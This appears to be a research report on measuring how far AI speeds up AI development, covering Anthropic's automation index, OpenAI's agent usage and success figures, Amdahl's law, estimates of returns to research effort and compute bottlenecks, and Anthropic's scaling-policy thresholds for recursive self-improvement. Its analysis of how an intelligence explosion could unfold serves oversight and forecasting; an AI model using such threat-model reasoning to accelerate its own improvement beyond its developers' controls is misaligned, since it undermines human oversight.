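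However, the test covers only a small part of taste. Someone had already thought of both ideas, judged them worth trying and, in most cases, got at least one of them to work. A researcher also has to come up with ideas, notice when a whole approach is failing, and decide how much evidence is enough. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues got those decisions wrong. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes also predict better than people which next step in a project is worth taking, and this skill is closer to what those agents lacked.

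The AI reviewer that the agents set up in that study never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human graders. This doesn't show that it had better taste than the agents, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. An outside AI reviewing tool that the agents also consulted recommended accepting early drafts. A fairer test would mix the agents' papers with the original papers and see whether AI reviewers preferred the right ones. If they did, developers could use the reviewers to train agents on open-ended research.

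In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training on several thousand scored examples took a model from guessing to beating the experts. If researchers find a way to score other parts of research taste automatically, models may soon improve at those too. Their current weakness in judgement is therefore not reliable evidence that an intelligence explosion is far off.

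## How much of their own research AI companies say AI does

An AI system could pass every test of research skill without having sped up any research, because its developer's staff might not use it, or might use it only for work that wasn't slowing them down. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems went from succeeding about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 to saturating the test fifteen months later. But those scores don't measure how many hours researchers used to spend reproducing papers, or what they now do with the time they save. Anthropic argues that only direct evidence from inside AI companies can show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

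In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published evidence of how much of their own research AI does. They used different measures, none of which directly gives the research speed-up, meaning how many times faster AI R&D proceeds with AI help than without it.

### Anthropic's automation index

On 17 September Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of the company's AI R&D its model Claude performs. The company used internal work records, including Slack messages, to rate the work on a scale of automation levels (AL) that Epoch AI had developed. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes four of the levels.

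| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People, with no AI involvement |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI identifies a problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution and deploys it, with no person involved |

Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August. By then, more than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so collaboration made up about two-thirds of the total.

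Even when Claude "leads," a person still writes the prompt and supervises, so the index doesn't imply that Claude decides what a quarter of Anthropic's researchers should study.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. That is practical, since no team of people could read all of a large company's records, but it could introduce two kinds of error. First, the records contain only what people and AI agents wrote down, so if a researcher corrects Claude several times and reports only the finished result, the task will look more automated than it was. Second, the line between "collaborates" and "leads" is a matter of judgement. Much of the work lies just below that line, so a small shift in where the rater draws it could move a lot of work from "collaborates" to "leads".

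### A steady advance that looks like a surge

The index rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, but this could happen even if the models improved at a constant pace. The automation levels form an ordinal scale, and the index measures only how much work has passed one point on it.

Suppose the difficulty of automating a company's tasks follows a bell curve. As models improve, the hardest task they can lead moves the same distance along the curve every six months. The table uses the distance that raises the share of tasks they can lead from 1 to 26 per cent in the first six months.

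| Time | Share of work AI leads | Rise over six months | Speed-up if that work took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | – | 1.01 |
| 6 months | 26% | 25 points | 1.35 |
| 12 months | 85% | 59 points | 6.7 |
| 18 months | 99.7% | 15 points | about 300 |

The share rises faster at first, as the limit moves through the middle of the curve, where most of the work is concentrated, and then slows because hardly any work is left. Neither change is due to the models improving faster or slower. The last column grows most when the share is growing least.

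### Amdahl's law

The last column uses Amdahl's law, a formula named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer helps only with the part of a job that they can share. If a share p of the original working time becomes s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI instantly does 26 hours of the work in a 100-hour project, 74 hours remain and the project runs 100/74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If AI instantly does 90 hours, ten remain and the project runs ten times as fast.

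| Share of time AI affects | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.2 | 100 |

Automating 90 per cent of the time spent on research makes research at most ten times as fast, and automating another 9 per cent can make it up to a hundred times as fast. Someone who tracked only the share of research that AI does might therefore worry less as its growth slowed, even though each further percentage point could speed up research more than the one before.

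As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, people couldn't review it quickly enough. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company regards this as a textbook example of Amdahl's law. OpenAI likewise expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

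The law assumes a fixed list of steps, though, and researchers can change the list. They might replace most human code review with automatic tests, or use AI to choose better experiments and so spend less time waiting for results. In either case the speed-up would exceed what the original shares of time implied. After 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's research, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

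By Amdahl's law, the overall speed-up also depends on how much Claude speeds up the work it doesn't lead, which the headline figure of 26 per cent leaves out. Suppose that Anthropic's percentages are shares of time, that the 26 per cent of work Claude leads takes no time, and that a tenth of the work is unaffected. Research as a whole then runs 1.6 times as fast if collaboration makes the remaining 64 per cent 1.2 times as fast, and 2.4 times as fast if collaboration doubles its speed. Most of the speed-up may therefore come from collaboration, but the index has no figure for how much time collaboration saves.

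### Shares of work and shares of time

The share of tasks AI leads can differ from the share of research time those tasks used to take. Suppose a company completes 100 tasks and AI leads 26 of them. If those 26 used to take an hour each and the rest take ten hours each, AI has taken over only 3 per cent of the original time, and research can run at most 1.04 times as fast. If the 26 used to take ten hours each and the rest take one hour each, those figures rise to 78 per cent and 4.5 times.

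AI may also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. Suppose staff carry out the same 100 tasks as before, and AI leads 35 new ones, such as extra charts or checks that used to seem too tedious. AI now leads 26 per cent of the 135 tasks, but hasn't saved staff any time. The extra work may still be useful, perhaps by catching a mistake before an expensive training run, but its value doesn't depend on its share of the tasks.

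Supervising Claude also takes time. If checking its work takes a quarter as long as doing that work used to, the tasks that took up 26 per cent of the time get done four times as fast. The work as a whole then goes 1.24 times as fast, instead of the 1.35 times it would if checking took no time.

The same problems affect the best-known statistic about AI in AI companies, the share of code it writes. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. If writing code took a fifth of a researcher's time, having AI do 80 per cent of it instantly would make research only 1.19 times as fast. AI can also raise its share without replacing any human effort. If people keep writing 100 lines a day and AI adds 400, AI's share is 80 per cent.

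### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed or how much direction it may need. A single milestone also can't show whether progress is speeding up.

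The measurements behind the claim are more useful than the claim itself. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each request its researchers made to coding agents would have taken a person, and to judge whether the agent succeeded. The company left out cases where the outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

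An update in November gave figures on the use of agents, including their success rates when working without help. The last column of the table shows each later figure divided by the earlier one.

| OpenAI's measure | Earlier | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% | 2-fold |
| Unaided success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% | 2.7-fold |
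| Agent time per researcher per day, in eight-hour workdays | 0.5 (May) | 5.7 | 11-fold |
| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | $1,500 (September) | $2,400 | 1.6-fold |

These figures imply very different rates of change. Use grew elevenfold in five months, while success on the longer tasks grew less than threefold in seven months. The dollar figure could also rise without agents doing more work, if researchers switched to a more expensive model.

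An agent-workday is eight hours of continuous running, which may produce more or less than a person's workday, since a good agent may finish a day's task in an hour and a bad one may spend the whole night on a mistake. The September report gave a similar figure of 3.1 agent-workdays, but it divided total agent time by total days of human labour. The November figure is per researcher per calendar day, so the two can't be compared to show a trend.

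The success rates vary as much by type of work as by length. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of requests to monitor training runs but only 25 per cent of requests to write software for running finished models. The rate for launching training runs was 35 per cent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026)

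The average therefore depends on what researchers ask for. If they divide their requests equally between monitoring runs and writing that software, the agents succeed 52 per cent of the time. If monitoring grows to four-fifths of the requests, the rate rises to 68 per cent even if the agents have not improved. The rate can also fall as models become more useful, because researchers who trust a new model may give it harder work. OpenAI warns that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what its researchers chose to delegate.

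OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using categories from Epoch AI that run from deciding what to study to communicating the results. All categories grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the output. This fits the agents' weak judgement on open-ended research questions, but output is a poor measure of planning, because a one-sentence decision to abandon a project may matter more than thousands of lines of code.

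### Fifteen minutes or two hours

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Naam drew a much less impressive number from OpenAI's September report. He estimated that the agents' 80 per cent time horizon on real research work was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and that July was no better than the average. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without help 86 per cent of the time. He concluded that AI was nowhere near able to run research by itself, which would require it to complete many tasks in sequence over weeks or months.

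Success on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, but the 80 per cent horizon could have stayed the same if the agents improved mainly at long tasks. If that horizon was 15 minutes in both months, and OpenAI's 2–4 hour tasks count as three-hour tasks, drawing METR's type of curve through those two points for each month gives the following results.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
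| 80% horizon (assumed) | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Success on three-hour tasks (OpenAI's figure) | 23% | 46% |
| 50% horizon (calculated) | 57 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Success on six-hour tasks (calculated) | 13% | 36% |

The calculated success rates for six-hour tasks almost match the 13 and 35 per cent that OpenAI reported for tasks of four to eight hours. The calculation is rough, because it applies Naam's reading of the September data to October, and OpenAI changed its method between the two reports. But it shows that the 80 per cent horizon could have shown no progress over the seven months in which the 50 per cent horizon more than doubled. Naam's later estimate of 16 minutes, from the November data, is consistent with a nearly flat 80 per cent horizon.

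The success rate on short tasks may also have a limit that has little to do with the models' ability. If one request in ten is too vague to carry out, no model can succeed more than 90 per cent of the time, and the 80 per cent horizon will stay short even as the models improve. Naam tried to correct for such requests in his November estimate, though the size of the correction is uncertain.

Naam reasonably argues that failures multiply when tasks are strung together, but they don't multiply as quickly as we might expect. If an agent had an 86 per cent chance of getting each quarter-hour of work right, and had to get all 24 right to finish a six-hour task, it would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. OpenAI's agents already did better than that in March, presumably because they noticed and fixed some of their own mistakes.

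Naam's figures also measure autonomy, and research can speed up a great deal without it. If an agent completes a six-hour task with half an hour of human help, it fails his test but makes the task up to 12 times as fast for the person. METR (2026) made a similar point in May when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research. It thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate AI R&D before automating all of it.

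Naam has a stronger case when he complains that Anthropic publishes less detail than OpenAI. Anthropic's index doesn't give success rates by length of task, so nobody can check it for differences between short and long tasks, which are important here.

### What the help is worth to staff

Anthropic staff who used the company's strongest internal model reported in interviews and informal polls that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model.

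People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks with AI tools than without them, but afterwards believed that the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. The trial is weak evidence about how much AI helps researchers today, because the tools have improved a great deal since then. When METR repeated the experiment, early results suggested a real speed-up, but many programmers were no longer willing to do some of their tasks without AI. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so leaving them out would make the benefit look smaller.

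In May, METR judged that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It cited such research, the survey's small sample, and the way the questions were framed.

OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up for three months to keep their access to the leading coding agents. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives the median answer as 40 per cent of their team's staff or 30 per cent of its computing power.

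These answers imply that 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, so agents make each person worth about 1.7 people. At 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, the agents would add only about two-thirds of a colleague's work. Similarly, 70 chips with agents would be worth 100 without, a factor of about 1.4. The answers are hypothetical, and a team that lost 40 per cent of its staff would drop its least promising projects first, so it might lose less than 40 per cent of its results, which would make the true factor for staff even smaller.

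Infobae reports a second poll with a higher result, in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a mid-career engineer may contribute less to a project than an average colleague on the team.

### From activity to better models

OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since January 2025, when the company began counting. But the company's computing power also grew a lot in that time, and more chips allow more experiments even without AI's help. More experiments also don't guarantee more discoveries. If a researcher goes from 10 experiments a week to 20, but the share that teach anything useful falls from half to a quarter, the researcher still gets five useful results a week. Some OpenAI researchers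 complained of "AI slop", meaning low-quality output that they had to review closely before using at scale.

A company can also change what it works on while its total use of computing power stays about the same. In August, OpenAI restricted experiments with GPT-6 Astra for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power used for one kind of training of Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. Researchers moved experiments on other models onto most of the idle chips, so total use hardly changed.

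OpenAI's count of requests for technical help comes closer to measuring time saved. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with failed experiments. The company knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over those questions, so the agents seem to have removed a delay, though nobody has reported how large it was.

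It is harder to count how many new ideas come from AI. Researchers credited people with all the main ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. Some of those who worked on pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. It isn't obvious how to divide the credit for such an idea, or how much later it would have worked without Codex.

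METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before does measure results, using scores on the company's internal version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

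This is far below the twelvefold gain that staff reported, but the two figures have different baselines. Staff compared their pace with how they would work with no AI, while METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with an earlier one, when its researchers already had some AI help. Amdahl's law could account for the rest of the gap. If AI makes 52 per cent of the work 12 times as fast, and the other 48 per cent is waiting for experiments and similar delays, research runs 1.9 times as fast overall. The gap would be explained equally well if staff had exaggerated. Nobody has published how much research time goes to each kind of work, which could show which explanation is right.

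METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers with access to it at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster, and promised that Anthropic would do its own analysis.

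Measures of results also arrive late. OpenAI's agents worked 11 times as many hours in October as in May, but much of the research behind the models it released in the autumn must have come before that increase. If the extra agents are speeding up research, the evidence will appear in later models. Counts of hours, tasks and dollars are available immediately, but they don't establish that research has sped up.

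## The returns to research effort, an estimate of whether progress feeds on itself

Even a large, well-measured speed-up in AI research wouldn't establish that an intelligence explosion had begun, because AI tools might double the pace of research once without causing any further acceleration. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement has to speed up the search for the next one by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding it. Economists express the balance between these two effects as a single number, the returns to research effort, or r.

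### From research effort to faster progress

Let A be the level of AI software. Researchers usually measure it by algorithmic efficiency, so if a new training method reaches the same performance with half the computing power, A doubles. Let R be the research effort behind the improvement. A standard model, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the economy as a whole, gives

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

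The constant c only sets the units. The exponent λ determines how much extra research speeds up progress. Doubling the effort doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β determines how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a team of constant size improves software half as fast, in percentage terms, once A has doubled.

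A team of constant size therefore slows down whenever β is positive. Full automation changes this, because the researchers are then software too. When A doubles, a company can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so R also doubles. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of A now has two effects. The additional researchers multiply the growth rate by 2^λ, and the harder ideas divide it by 2^β. The first effect is larger if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, r is 2 and every doubling raises the growth rate by 41 per cent. If we swap the two values, r is 0.5 and every doubling lowers the growth rate by 29 per cent, so software still improves, but more and more slowly.

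Researchers can estimate r from past data without knowing λ or β separately. If software and research effort both grew at steady rates, the effect of extra effort must have exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. That happens only if r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort doubled once a year while software doubled twice a year, r was 2.

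### Estimates from papers and chess programs

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r for three fields of AI, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and earlier estimates of algorithmic efficiency as a proxy for software. The central estimates ranged from about 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration after full automation. But the 90 per cent intervals were wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, the only interval entirely above 1.

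The data on chess programs are better, and their estimated r is lower. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an estimate of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, and calls the overall evidence inconclusive.

Paper counts are a crude measure of effort. Modern language models rely on a technique called residual connections, which came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the work behind them. Ho and Whitfill also tried data from OpenAI. From late 2022, the company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Training efficiency grew about threefold a year, so r is about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1.

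This second method leaves out researchers outside OpenAI, including the academics whose ideas OpenAI uses. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise the estimate of r.

### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculated how fast progress would accelerate if AI took over all AI R&D and these historical returns persisted. They averaged the estimates for the three fields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of software then raises the growth rate by 31 per cent, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 8.5 doublings, or 17 months.

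The result depends on more than r. The following table keeps the first doubling at 4.5 months and changes λ and β.

| λ | β | r | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 23 months | 3,700-fold |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 44 months | 14 million-fold |
| 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.08 | 60 months | 10 billion-fold |

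The first three rows have the same r, but the third takes more than twice as long as the first. This is because the ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, while the difference between them determines the speed. Chan and colleagues' λ is also high, implying that doubling research effort would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord and Tadepalli both use models in which λ is at most 1.

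In the last row, r is above 1, but software would have to improve by a factor of ten billion before the pace of progress rose tenfold. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, and nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then. An r slightly above 1 could therefore produce a mild acceleration that ended long before it compressed years of progress into months.

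### What A has to measure

The derivation treats software as one number, A, so it faces the same difficulty of finding a single scale. The threshold of 1 applies only if doubling A doubles the supply of research labour. Suppose we recorded the square of A instead. Every doubling of software would count as two doublings, and a historical estimate of 0.8 would become 1.6 with no change in the world. The threshold on the new scale would be 2, but someone who didn't know how that scale related to research labour would still compare the estimate with 1.

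Inference efficiency, or how efficiently models run, is the closest to the right scale because it determines how many copies a company can run. But Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of r for AI R&D use training efficiency. More efficient training can produce a more capable model instead of more copies, and nobody knows how many extra researchers such a model is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they call potentially questionable.

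Switching to a general score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't help, because its zero point is arbitrary. If research effort doubled while the index rose from 150 to 165 points, r would be about 0.14. If Epoch had added 100 to every score, the same progress would give an r of about 0.08.

Ho and Whitfill ask whether doubling researchers' intelligence helps as much as doubling their number. If intelligence helps much more, existing estimates of r are too low. But intelligence may have grown more slowly than efficiency, in which case an r based on intelligence would be lower.

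### Conflicting rates of progress

Researchers who agree to measure efficiency still disagree about how fast it has grown. Suppose research effort doubles every year. If efficiency triples each year, it doubles about 1.6 times for each doubling of effort, so r is about 1.6. If efficiency grows sixfold, r is about 2.6. The table compares published growth rates, most of them collected by Tadepalli. It also includes a column that assumes research effort grows 2.36-fold a year, which Tadepalli estimated from staff numbers at leading AI companies.

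| What the estimate measures | Gain per year | r if effort doubles | r if effort grows 2.36-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency, without gains that depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Computing needed for a fixed score in image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Computing needed to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Computing needed to run a model at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.7 | 1.4 |
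| Training efficiency, inferred from many benchmarks | 6.3-fold | 2.7 | 2.1 |

The last row converts the 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues took from the work behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Much larger figures come from the price of running a model at a fixed level of capability, which has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level. But Tadepalli notes that prices also reflect better chips, companies' pricing decisions, and extra training that makes small models as good as large ones. Treating the whole fall as software progress would overstate r.

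The smallest figure comes from an experiment by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained older model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the scale of leading models. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

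Scale-dependent gains can look like a series of discoveries. Suppose a new design matches the old one with half the computing in a small training run, and with a tenth of the computing in a run a thousand times larger. A company that adopts the design and then buys more chips will see the measured gain rise from twofold to tenfold without finding any new ideas. In a software-driven explosion the stock of chips stays fixed, so this source of improvement would disappear. This probably biases estimates of r upward when they are based on years of rapid growth in computing.

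The true value of r may be higher than 0.1. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is one of the scale-dependent innovations, but it still took research to invent. Automated researchers might find further designs that work well on the chips a company already has. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also argues that some analyses underestimated software progress, and that correcting them makes an explosion seem more likely. It suggests that most of the progress may have come from better data. That leaves open how far AI systems could keep improving the data by themselves, which Chan and colleagues expect to be easier in programming and mathematics than in biology.

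The growth of research effort is just as uncertain. Tadepalli combines the first four rates in the table into a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. With his staff figure, this gives an r of 1.07. Adding spending on experiments to the measure of effort would lower r to 0.8. Counting research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which grew only about 23 per cent a year, would raise r to 4.4. The choice of which people and machines to count can therefore decide whether r predicts an explosion.

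### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and automated researchers would too. If software gets better while the stock of chips stays fixed, the number of automated researchers grows but the computing available for experiments doesn't.

How much this matters depends on how easily extra researchers can make up for scarce chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high if one input can easily replace another and zero if research needs both in fixed proportions, as a taxi service needs drivers and cars. They derive a different condition for each case.

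| How well researchers can replace computing | Elasticity | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|---|
| Easily | Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Moderately | Exactly 1 | r above 1 after multiplying it by labour's share of research effort |
| Poorly | Below 1 | Ideas that get easier to find as software improves |

In the last case, the chips set a ceiling on effective research effort that extra researchers can't raise. An explosion then requires β to be negative. Whitfill and Wu observe that a constant team of human researchers could also produce an explosion under that condition, and hardly anyone believes that AI research works like this.

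Progress fades even in the middle case. Ho and Whitfill estimate that labour's share is about a third, so a company would need eight times as many researchers to double its research effort. They would then divide all their estimates of r by three, which lowers their central figures from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6.

Whitfill and Wu's data don't settle which case applies. According to Tadepalli, they found an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted all research computing, so the original condition would still apply. When they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest models, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Which estimate is relevant depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments or must test ideas at full scale.

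Chan and colleagues reply that researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, and that AI could improve these predictions. Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. But the same improvements allow the largest training runs to be more ambitious, so the savings help only if experiments don't have to grow along with the models they inform.

### Tasks that resist automation

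The condition r > 1 assumes that AI does all the research. For the period before it does, Tadepalli replaces the single measure of software with two, efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research an AI does per unit of computing on the tasks it can perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. Each has its own r, and both values must exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself.

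Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to tenfold when AI does 90 per cent of research tasks, but the limit is higher if researchers can partly make up for a lack of work on some tasks with more work on others. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far they can do this, the limit is about 370-fold. No one has estimated the extent of this substitution for AI research, so he borrowed a figure from a model of the wider economy. High efficiency can bring research closer to the limit, but only better capability can raise it.

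Gains in capability without gains in efficiency fail for a different reason. If AI learns to do more tasks but each chip supports no more automated research than before, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Ideas keep getting harder to find, but the workforce doesn't grow to match.

Tadepalli estimates the return for capability using METR's time horizon. He attributes 46 per cent of the horizon's growth to software and estimates that each doubling lets AI take over 60 per cent of the remaining human work. This gives a return of 3.45, well above the 1.07 for efficiency. But the 60 per cent comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If he had fitted his curve to all tasks above one hour, he would have estimated about 30 per cent per doubling and a return of about 1.4.

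Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within their plausible ranges. Tadepalli stresses that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. The simulations are more useful for showing which measurements are missing. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of them. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together would.

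His two-number model leaves out the computing power used for experiments, and it treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at that task. If such judgement is worth more than any number of ordinary researchers, the model understates the chance of an explosion.

In other models, the results depend heavily on the assumption about bottlenecks. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes an economic model in which automating 13 per cent of tasks would be enough for explosive growth, assuming that work only people can do never becomes a bottleneck. When the model includes such bottlenecks, growth tends to trail off unless AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough.

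### How long each round takes

The formula for r also assumes that improvements feed back into research continuously. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, each doubling takes less time than the last, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. The doublings take 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on, so software would become infinitely good within 19 months. The formula must stop describing real research at some point before then, but it is unclear how early.

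Ord focuses on what he calls generation time, the time one trip around the feedback loop takes. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and in the calculation, each doubling from the third onwards would take less time than that. Developers would have to fit several doublings into each generation, shorten the training runs, or keep improving a model after its main training. Chan and colleagues consider the last two possible but don't know how far either can be taken.

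Ord proves that software can't become infinitely good in a finite time unless the time between generations shrinks towards zero fast enough. Larger gains in each generation can't make up for a fixed delay between them. If generation time has a minimum, progress may speed up for a while and then settle at a high but steady growth rate. For example, suppose each generation improves software by 50%, and automation cuts the generation time from six months to a minimum of one. Progress becomes six times as fast and then stops accelerating.

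Ord also doubts that measurements over a few years can confirm an explosion. The returns might exceed 1 now and fall below 1 later, or the reverse, and we can't infer the whole path from a short stretch without strong assumptions about the formula. Even if monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent kept rising in the same pattern, growth needn't reach infinity. He would still treat returns above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and he wants companies to track their generation times as well.

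His analysis partly avoids the problem of scales. Whether growth is faster than exponential can depend on whether we record a quantity or its logarithm, but if a quantity becomes infinite by some date, so does its logarithm. However, real systems will hit some limit first, so an observer will never see a quantity become infinite.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ordinary feedback loops AI has long had from self-sustaining acceleration. In self-sustaining acceleration, AI can speed up its own progress even if outside inputs, such as human labour or the computing power used for training, do not grow.

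In a research note, METR (2026) says it wants to know whether to expect the already rapid growth in capabilities to accelerate. Chan and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, conclude that productivity gains from the systems available by mid-2026 had not reached the level needed for this, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

METR's later estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is consistent with this. Anthropic was still buying more computing power, so the estimate can't show what would have happened with fixed resources. AI could cause most of a real acceleration and still be unable to sustain it without more computing power.

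An acceleration that can't sustain itself may also matter a great deal. Ord points out that a one-off tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year. Chan and colleagues regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion, but their definition by pace requires only that years of progress be compressed into months. A tenfold speed-up would do that even if r were below 1 and the pace never rose again.

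Ho and Whitfill think researchers can learn little more from historical data and should run experiments instead. A company could randomly assign its researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they improve its software. That would show directly how far extra labour can replace chips. Testing whether the researchers' innovations work at the largest scale would be harder, because it would take enough computing power for a leading training run, which very few organisations have.

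## Rules that depend on the pace of progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the precautions it plans to take as its models become more dangerous. One threshold for these precautions is AI doubling the pace of progress. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported that its newest model had not met this threshold, but the next day it told investors that the company had met it.

### Two years of progress in one

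*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold. One is to build a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would see in two years at its baseline pace.

Progress must be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the pace of its best extended period without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic notes that doubling its researchers' productivity isn't the same as doubling the pace of progress, since research also depends on computing power and on waiting for experiments to finish.

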